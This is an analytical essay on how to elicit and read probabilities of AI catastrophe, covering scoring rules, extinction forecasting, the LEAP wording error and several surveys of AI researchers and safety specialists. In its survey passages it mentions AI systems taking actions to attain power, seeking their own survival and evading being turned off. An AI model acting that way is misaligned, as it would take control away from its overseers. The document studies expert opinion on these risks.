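Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will be hard to control. She thinks a pause in development would halve the risk of catastrophe, from 40% to 20% if control is hard and from 4% to 2% if it is easy. She also expects governments to pause mainly when they see trouble, with a probability of 60% if control is hard and 10% if it is easy. Her probability of catastrophe is then about 15% given a pause and 10% without one, because a pause would be a sign that control had turned out to be hard. A reader who saw only these figures would wrongly conclude that she thinks pauses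 are dangerous. To learn what she thinks a pause would achieve, the elicitor has to specify why it happens, for example "suppose governments agreed to a pause next month for reasons unrelated to new evidence of danger".

### Paying for honest answers

People may adjust their answers to look sensible, to please an employer or to draw attention to a cause. Forecasting tournaments counter this with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. For yes-or-no events, LEAP uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

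Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 10% chance. If she reports 10%, her expected score is

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.090.

If she reports 1%, it is

0.1 × (1 − 0.01)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.098.

Honesty pays, and it does so for any belief. With a true belief p and a reported probability q, the expected score works out as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p.

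Because the second term is a square, the rule barely penalizes errors about very small probabilities. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1% but reports zero worsens her expected score by only 0.000001, so she has little reason to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

Murphy and colleagues note that awarding large cash prizes for the top scores can encourage extreme forecasts. A forecaster who needs to finish first gains little from a safe, middling score and may do better by gambling on an answer that few others have given.

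Scoring rules can't reward a forecaster for honesty when her true answer is a range, unless she has further information about how someone will use it. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that, without this information, the only rules that don't punish her for reporting her true range give every possible answer the same score. Someone asking for a forecast can still request a range, such as "between 5% and 20%", and will often learn something from it, but can't use a score to encourage an honest answer.

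### Why the method fails for extinction

All of this assumes that someone will score the forecast whichever way the event turns out, but nobody will be left to do so after human extinction. The forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is 10% will therefore be scored only if people survive. Her score would then be 0.1² = 0.0100 if she reported 10%, and 0.01² = 0.0001 if she reported 1%. Since lower scores are better, she does better by understating the risk, and best by reporting zero, whatever she believes.

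The same holds for any disaster that destroys the tournament or makes its prizes worthless. Forecasters may well answer honestly anyway, out of professional pride or because they care about the subject. But organisers who promise to score an extinction forecast in the usual way are relying on those motives, because the scoring gives forecasters an incentive to understate the risk.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have a purer form of this problem. A trader who thinks an ordinary event has a 10% chance of happening would pay up to 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. If the event is human extinction by the end of 2036, the same contract is worth nothing to her, because she couldn't collect. Anyone who sells it keeps the money in every future where money is useful. The price should therefore be near zero even if every trader expects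 extinction, so a low price is not evidence of safety.

Paying the pessimist in advance solves part of this problem. A sceptic gives her $100 today, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity still exists. On an ordinary loan at 4% a year, she would repay $148. If she sees a 10% chance of extinction by then, she should agree to repay up to $164, or about 5.1% a year. Her belief in a 10% risk therefore adds about one percentage point to the interest rate she should accept, and the sceptic's doubts about whether she will repay him could easily have a larger effect.

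Markets on the smaller AI disasters that Harford preferred as a subject for forecasts don't suffer from this, since people survive to collect.

### Scoring people against each other

Ezra Karger, an economist who works with FRI, and his co-authors proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions whose answers nobody will be able to check. It goes as follows:

1. The organiser divides the forecasters into two groups that can't consult each other.
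2. Every forecaster predicts the median answer of the other group, knowing that its members face the same task.
3. The organiser collects the answers and scores each forecaster by how close they came to the other group's median.

Scores are ready within days, without waiting to see whether the event happens. A forecaster who expects the other group to study the evidence carefully has a reason to study it too, because her best guess at the truth is also a decent guess at their median.

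*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies of reciprocal scoring by the method's inventors. The first used questions with checkable answers and randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, a proper scoring rule or no scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced clearly more accurate answers than no scoring. It was slightly less accurate than the proper rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two scored groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. The second study applied the method to outcomes that nobody could observe, so it showed how to run the procedure but couldn't test its accuracy.

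The first study also tested the method under easier conditions than a real application would offer. Participants were trying to match superforecasters, and may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. Two groups of AI researchers estimating the risk of extinction would have no such reference point. If everyone expects everyone else to say 5%, then 5% earns the best score, even if they all privately believe 1% or 30%. Similarly, a researcher who believes 40% but expects the others to say 3% would score best by writing 3%. A careful organiser therefore also asks for each person's own belief and leaves that answer unscored.

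### Letting a later panel decide

Another substitute is to score forecasts against better-informed opinion at a later date. The organiser fixes the date and the exact question that a panel will answer then. Forecasters predict the panel's answer now and receive their scores once the panel has replied. LEAP uses this method for questions that no data source can settle. Its organisers ask panelists to "nowcast", meaning to give their best estimate of the true value on the fixed date, and plan to reward honest nowcasts by comparing panelists' answers with each other.

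For extinction, the question might be "What median probability of extinction by 2100 will this panel give in 2030?" Forecasters could be scored in four years, and the panel would have seen four more years of AI development. But the forecasters would be predicting an opinion, so if the panel were complacent in 2030, those who had predicted its complacency would score highest. And the panel can answer only if its members are still alive in 2030, so the method can't measure the risk of a catastrophe before then.

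### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is designed to reduce social pressure among experts. A facilitator sends the same questions to a group of experts, who answer privately and give reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the main arguments and the answers, usually their median and spread. Everyone answers again, and those far from the median explain why they did or didn't change their answers. The facilitator repeats this for a set number of rounds or until answers stop changing much, then reports the final distribution.

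Anonymity lets junior researchers contradict famous ones, and lets famous researchers change their minds without embarrassment. But people may also move their estimates towards the median just to match the group. An elicitor can check for this by reading the reasons people give. If the estimates moved closer together and nobody cited a new argument or fact, the agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* credits conservation biologists with important innovations in structured elicitation of this general kind, and says people who study existential risk should know such techniques better.

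Exchanging arguments does not guarantee agreement either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and superforecasters four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

Organisers can also reward forecasters for their reasoning rather than the number they give. LEAP did this with a question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. FRI told panelists that it would never resolve the question, because the answer is inherently subjective. It offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful written explanations.

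### How a share of votes became a probability

One question in LEAP's first round asked experts to predict the judgment of a later panel. FRI described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the moderate one an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best human minds and workers. FRI then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description in December 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

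When Murphy and colleagues published these results on 10 November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world that most closely resembled the rapid scenario. Within days, Yarrow Bouchard objected on the Effective Altruism Forum, where FRI had announced the results. Bouchard pointed out that a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning, since her chance might be 70% or 90%.

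The blogger titotal worked through the consequences and raised them with FRI. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 28%. That is her best answer if FRI scores her by squared error, but if it uses absolute error, her best answer is 10%, the share she thinks most likely. Conversely, an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate would answer 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake.

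By 2 December FRI had corrected the report and its announcement, which now stated that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question's design, arguing that a predicted vote can be scored, unlike a private opinion about "rapid progress". They also said the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, which is fair, since it concerned one of 18 questions.

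The correction fixed the description but couldn't recover what the experts believed. At least one participant said afterwards that he had given his own probability of each scenario, and others probably did the same, because the instruction about panelists came at the start of several pages of descriptions. The 23% therefore mixes predicted votes and probabilities in unknown proportions.

Bouchard also complained about the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one had AI handling roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take a person about eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress still had to pick it. FRI's phrase "best matching" allows for this, but a reader who sees only "28% slow" would not know that the figure may include slower progress than the scenario describes.

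FRI had vetted its questions, and it still had to drop one about AI in classrooms because forecasters read it in opposite ways. Anyone writing a question can lower the odds of such trouble by working through a few steps:

1. State the event, the deadline and any condition precisely enough that two strangers would agree on whether each had been met.
2. If the question has a condition, ask how likely the condition is, and specify how it comes about.
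3. Let people give any number, show it back to them both as a percentage and as "1 in X", and let them revise it.
4. If answers must total 100%, include an option for everything else and report means.
5. Ask for people's own beliefs and their predictions of other people's answers in separate questions.
6. Tell respondents how you will score them. If the event could leave nobody to do the scoring, pay for good reasons or use one of the substitutes.
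7. Before sending the question out, have five people explain it back in their own words.
8. Publish the exact wording next to the result, and keep it if you ask again, as FRI could in 2026 when it returned to its 2040 question for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

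## What AI researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Newspapers mostly quote one result, the median 5% chance of human extinction or something similar. Respondents also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and those answers show more of what they expect.

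### Who gets the invitation

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 it wrote to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied, about 21%. In 2022 it invited a random half of the previous year's authors from the same conferences, and 738 replied, or 17%. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and 2,778 replied, or 15%. The latest survey went to 19,874 addresses and drew 2,052 replies, or 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 replies.

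The organisers pay people to reply. In 2023 they offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied far more often, so the organisers then made the offer to everyone. Their e-mails described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part.

Most questions go to a random fraction of respondents, which keeps the survey to about 15 minutes. The wording each person sees is also random. In 2023 the organisers asked when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers put a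 50% chance 34 years away. Since the two groups differed only by chance, the wording must explain nearly all of the gap.

### Five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad

Every respondent is asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to give a probability for each of the five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The question includes rapid growth in human flourishing as the example of an extremely good outcome and human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. It sets no deadline and doesn't mention policy.

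The table gives the median answers. It includes a 2019 survey in which another team put the same choice to NeurIPS and ICML authors and received 524 replies.

| Survey | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2019 (other team) | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| 2022 | 10% | – | – | – | 5% |
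| 2023, researchers in academia | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 2023, researchers in industry | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the 2022 medians for only the extremely good and extremely bad outcomes in its text, and shows the others in a chart. Among all 2023 respondents, those two medians were again 10% and 5%, respectively. Neither Portfolio nor a Czech article on the December 2024 survey, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports the answers to this question.

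The 2016 medians add up to only 80%, because medians, unlike means, don't have to total 100%. Readers also can't add the first two columns to get the median probability of a good outcome. Suppose one researcher gives 70% to "extremely good" and nothing to "on balance good", a second does the reverse, and a third gives 10% to each. The two medians are 10% each and add up to 20%, but the median probability of a good outcome is 70%.

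In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. This figure is a share of people, not a probability, and it would be the same if all of them thought good outcomes were only slightly more likely. Even among these net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

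About a third of all respondents expected AI to turn out well but still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33). In all, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so most of that 58% expected AI to turn out well.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The mean for an extremely bad outcome then fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though GPT-4 and Hinton's warnings had come out between the two surveys. However, only 559 people answered this question in 2022, compared with 2,704 in 2023.

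### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts also asks more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent sees one version of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results, with means in brackets:

| What the respondent gives a probability for | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
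| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so a catastrophe caused by lost control can't be more probable than one caused by AI in any way. Yet respondents gave the narrower event a higher probability in both years, probably because the mention of lost control made a catastrophe easier to picture. Wording alone can produce a difference as small as the one between 5% and 10%.

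The five-outcome question gave a still lower mean of 9% for "extremely bad" in 2023. The question assumes HLMI, which should raise the answer if it has any effect. Dividing the probability among five outcomes probably lowered it, and some respondents may have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad".

Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, answered her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because respondents' written comments mention other disasters and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Headlines that call the 5% a "risk of extinction" therefore overstate what respondents said.

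### The answers of December 2024

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026. The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but far less so than the doubling of the median suggests. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, 47% had already done so on the first version of the question, so a few more were enough to double the median. The mean on that version rose by only about two percentage points.

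These answers are also older than their publication date suggests. The respondents, who had published in 2023, replied in December 2024, before developers released any of the 2025 and 2026 models. They gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, five years earlier than respondents had estimated in 2023, but they put the 50% date for automating every occupation at 2098. Their other answers have probably changed since.

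According to Portfolio, the organisers warn that their sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. In 2023, industry and academic respondents gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%. This only slightly eases the concern, because "industry" includes many firms that are far from building the most advanced systems.

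### Alignment and the pace of progress

AI Impacts has also asked about alignment, describing the problem with computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now. These ratings can't be converted into a probability that a technical solution exists, because a hard problem may still have one.

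Most respondents also doubted that users would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices by 2028, with 61% giving this a chance of 40% or less. But of eleven traits that some leading systems might have by 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median answer fell below even odds. Many respondents evidently expected that people wouldn't be able to explain AI systems' choices, but didn't expect the systems to seek power.

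Support for more safety research has grown from 49% of respondents in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024. Respondents agree much less about how fast AI should progress. When asked in 2024 which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 34% chose faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" rose only from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. A researcher can take the danger seriously and still not want a slowdown, perhaps because of what AI could do for medicine, or because they doubt that slowing down would make anyone safer.

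### The people who did not reply

At least 85% of the researchers did not respond, and they may think differently from those who did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. It also objected that questions about extinction promote the idea they are meant to measure.

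Grace first replies that the response rate is normal. The median rate was 26% in one review of 199 surveys, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Grace is right about this, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

The best evidence that the survey did not mainly attract worried researchers comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. At most, the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Like respondents overall, they gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, and they seem unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. Few people seem to have quit in protest, since 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey.

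Some groups were less likely to reply, which affected the results in different ways. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was 10%, so more replies from them would have raised the overall figure.

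As for pleasing funders, Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents so that more of them reply. She argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing a bias that one secretly wanted.

Even a modest difference between the people who replied and those who didn't could still move the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49% of the silent researchers would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%:

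0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × 0.49 ≈ 0.50.

A gap of nine or ten percentage points would therefore be enough, and Grace's evidence doesn't rule out one that size. But however the researchers who didn't respond would have answered, about 1,000 published AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

A survey can be much more misleading when respondents know its subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that at the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median answer was in the 40–60% range even before the discussion began. The organisers adapted their question from AI Impacts, and the changed wording may partly explain the result.

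### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

People who build AI systems aren't necessarily good at predicting how those systems will affect the world. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says this itself, and its results supply some evidence. The expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years closer in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. Respondents also disagree so widely on many questions that most of them must be far off, although the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate.

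In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 results, one critic doubted that so many respondents could all be experts. Another participant replied that the organisers had set out to survey machine learning researchers and never claimed that those researchers had special knowledge of risk. That is a fair defence of the survey, but a weaker defence of journalists who cite the respondents as experts.

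Grace gives two reasons to survey AI researchers anyway. First, people used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the answers show that this is false even if every estimate is poor. Second, governments have to act on somebody's guess, so they may as well hear from people who know the technology. The first reason is very hard to dispute, but the second doesn't show that AI researchers guess better than anyone else. Grace treats their forecasts as rough estimates that need closer study.

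Grace is less convincing on very small probabilities. She argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. But the college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did arrive at 5%, and they gave far lower answers when the format changed. AI researchers are more used to numbers and probably less easily swayed by the format, but Grace knows of no other test of the effect, on them or on anyone else.

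### Surveys that seem to disagree

Müller and Bostrom had asked about the same range of five outcomes in 2012 and 2013. On average, the 170 respondents gave 24% to an extremely good outcome, 28% to a good one, 17% to neutral, 13% to bad and 18% to extremely bad. The 18% is twice AI Impacts' mean for 2023, but answers varied widely among the poll's four groups. People who had attended conferences on human-level AI gave 24% to the worst outcome, while a group drawn from the most-cited AI authors gave 8%. That is close to AI Impacts' 9%, so most of the difference between the two surveys may be due to who was surveyed.

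Academics in other polls also expressed both hope and worry. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors described themselves as optimistic about where AI will end up. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This need not contradict AI Impacts' results, since someone might give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about deepfakes, which are already here. AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in much the same way in December 2024. 83% said AI making false information easy to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while fewer than half said the same of either of two scenarios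 about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

This seems to be the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed answers. Grace says it was 53% larger than her own 2023 survey, which would mean about 4,250 respondents. Her criticisms are reasonable, but she doesn't need them to defend her results, because the two surveys asked about different things.

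In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. The experts' figure is lower than the 68% who were net optimists in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but Pew asked about one country and a fixed period, while AI Impacts asked about all of humanity in the long run. An expert could expect AI to benefit the country for twenty years and still see a 10% chance that humanity eventually loses control of it. Pew's result is therefore better evidence of the gap between experts and the public than of the likelihood of catastrophe.

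Much higher probabilities can also be consistent with these surveys if they are for less severe outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. But the examples given of "catastrophic" were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without making human extinction more likely.

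### The survey reported in November 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is probably a poll by the online publication Cybernews, which matches in subject and timing. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October. Playtech puts support for slowing down at almost 40%, so if both reports describe the same poll, the rest of Sandle's majority would be people who want development to stop.

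Playtech's risk figures are plausibility ratings, not probabilities. About 30% of respondents found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, while 19.4% expected it to be somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative.

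The 9.7% is the share of respondents who expected the worst, ten out of 103, not a probability of disaster like AI Impacts' median of 10%. Even with a random sample of that size, shares near one half could be off by about ten percentage points. The poll took place a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's post, when the danger was widely covered in the news. Unlike AI Impacts' respondents, these researchers had seen the models of 2025 and 2026, but their answers can't show whether the median probability has changed since December 2024.

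## What AI safety specialists answer, and who gets asked

AI safety specialists tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leading figures in existential risk. It asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, compared with 10% and 18% in AI Impacts' latest survey of the wider field.

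The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half were between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. Those who expected human-level AI sooner gave somewhat higher risk estimates. The correlation between expected date and risk estimate was −0.25, so differences over dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

The question didn't mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and their median for AI alone may be below 25%. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another excluded cases where humanity deliberately hands power to a successor species that shares many of its values. A third put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent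 disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their lives even now.

### The invitation list

When the organisers published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that most invitations had gone to one intellectual circle, centred on effective altruism and a couple of its shared offices. He guessed that this circle represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Before the poll, the organisers had also pointed attendees to memos by prominent members of the circle. They then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders.

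One of the organisers accepted that the event selects for certain beliefs, which he thought fair for a meeting about existential risk. He disputed the influence of the memos, because attendees' votes soon decided which ones got attention and many people had probably answered before reading any. This defence is reasonable, and the complaint about memos mainly concerned the survey's questions on spending priorities, but the defence doesn't apply to the complaint about invitations. A second critic named five other schools of thought, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI, and an attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

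### Two questions from 2021

An older survey shows how much the mix of organisations can matter. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and several other organisations. Forty-four replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been:

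1. because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research (median 20%, mean about 30%);
2. because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended (median 30%, mean about 40%).

For the first question, Bensinger asked people to compare the actual future with one in which humanity had made an enormous research effort. His example was ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built advanced AI.

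It is tempting to read the gap of ten percentage points as the chance that researchers find a solution and nobody uses it. To see why that is wrong, let A be the probability of a disaster from misaligned AI that the enormous effort would have prevented, B the probability of one that it wouldn't have prevented, and C the probability of any other disaster that it would have prevented. Then

second answer − first answer = (A + B) − (A + C) = B − C.

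If people read the questions as Bensinger intended, B must average at least ten percentage points, since C can't be negative. The respondents therefore saw a substantial risk that even a vast research programme wouldn't remove. B includes both the case where no technical solution exists and the case where developers ignore a good one. One respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, gave both reasons and added that safe systems might always be less capable and lose out to competitors.

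Some respondents read the questions differently. One counted failures to apply the research under the first question. Another answered 15% and 30%, and said the gap would nearly disappear if the ten thousand researchers built the AI themselves instead of handing over a blueprint.

The average also depended on who replied. On the second question, the five people who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80%, while those who named another organisation averaged 28%. Leaving out the five MIRI respondents lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 such respondents (58%) did so on the first question.

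Another team surveyed 75 specialists at an overlapping set of organisations at around the same time. The respondents' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and their mean was 23%, although the question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have raised the answers. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. Unlike in Bensinger's survey, respondents picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have lowered their answers. Some of Bensinger's respondents may also have given higher answers because they knew he thought the risk was high.

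### An audience that chose to come

The Harvard audience in March 2026 was more obviously self-selected. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, MIRI's president, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then answered counterarguments and questions for most of an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he co-wrote with the moderator, reports that the 89 matched respondents' mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it.

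Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. Newcomers changed their answers the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, which is too few to show a trend.

The event had no comparison group, so the rise could partly reflect a wish to agree with a speaker people had just heard. The answers from before the talk are more useful. In those, people who already knew a lot about the arguments gave about the same estimates as people who knew little. This appears to count against the idea that learning about AI risk makes people worry, though the audience chose to attend, which could hide a link that exists among people in general. Someone who knows little about AI but still attends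 a talk about a book with that title is probably worried already.

### Nordic experts and laboratory staff

The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the chance that, before 2050, advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest estimates, 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

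A third group said that people know far too little to give an estimate. Any average of the estimates would leave out this group, whose members may feel most strongly that the numbers are worthless. The three professors also share a university and a subject, so they may have persuaded one another. This makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers.

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, released video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn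 companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. According to SMARTmania, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and released 12. The series is good evidence that some people with inside knowledge are frightened. It also makes it harder to believe that such fears are only marketing, although Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to distrust her because the company pays her. The interviews can't show how common the fear is among the thousands of people who work at these companies.

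### Does knowing more go with worrying more?

Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people with a background in machine learning, about 10% of those he e-mailed. They rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

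People who knew more about instrumental convergence agreed less with that statement, with a correlation of −0.23. The difference was larger for familiarity with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The survey didn't ask for probabilities, so it can't show that people who know these ideas have a higher P(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites Field as showing that differences in exposure to safety ideas partly explain why experts disagree on P(doom).

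The correlation is also weak, and a small group could account for nearly all of it. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and familiarity scores varied as widely as agreement did, those two gaps alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated among the other 91%.

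The abstract understates respondents' familiarity with instrumental convergence. It reports that only 21% had heard of the concept, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In the detailed results, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it.

### Does study cause concern, or concern cause study?

Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature. If so, specialists are more worried because they have studied the arguments, and sceptics who studied them would often change their minds.

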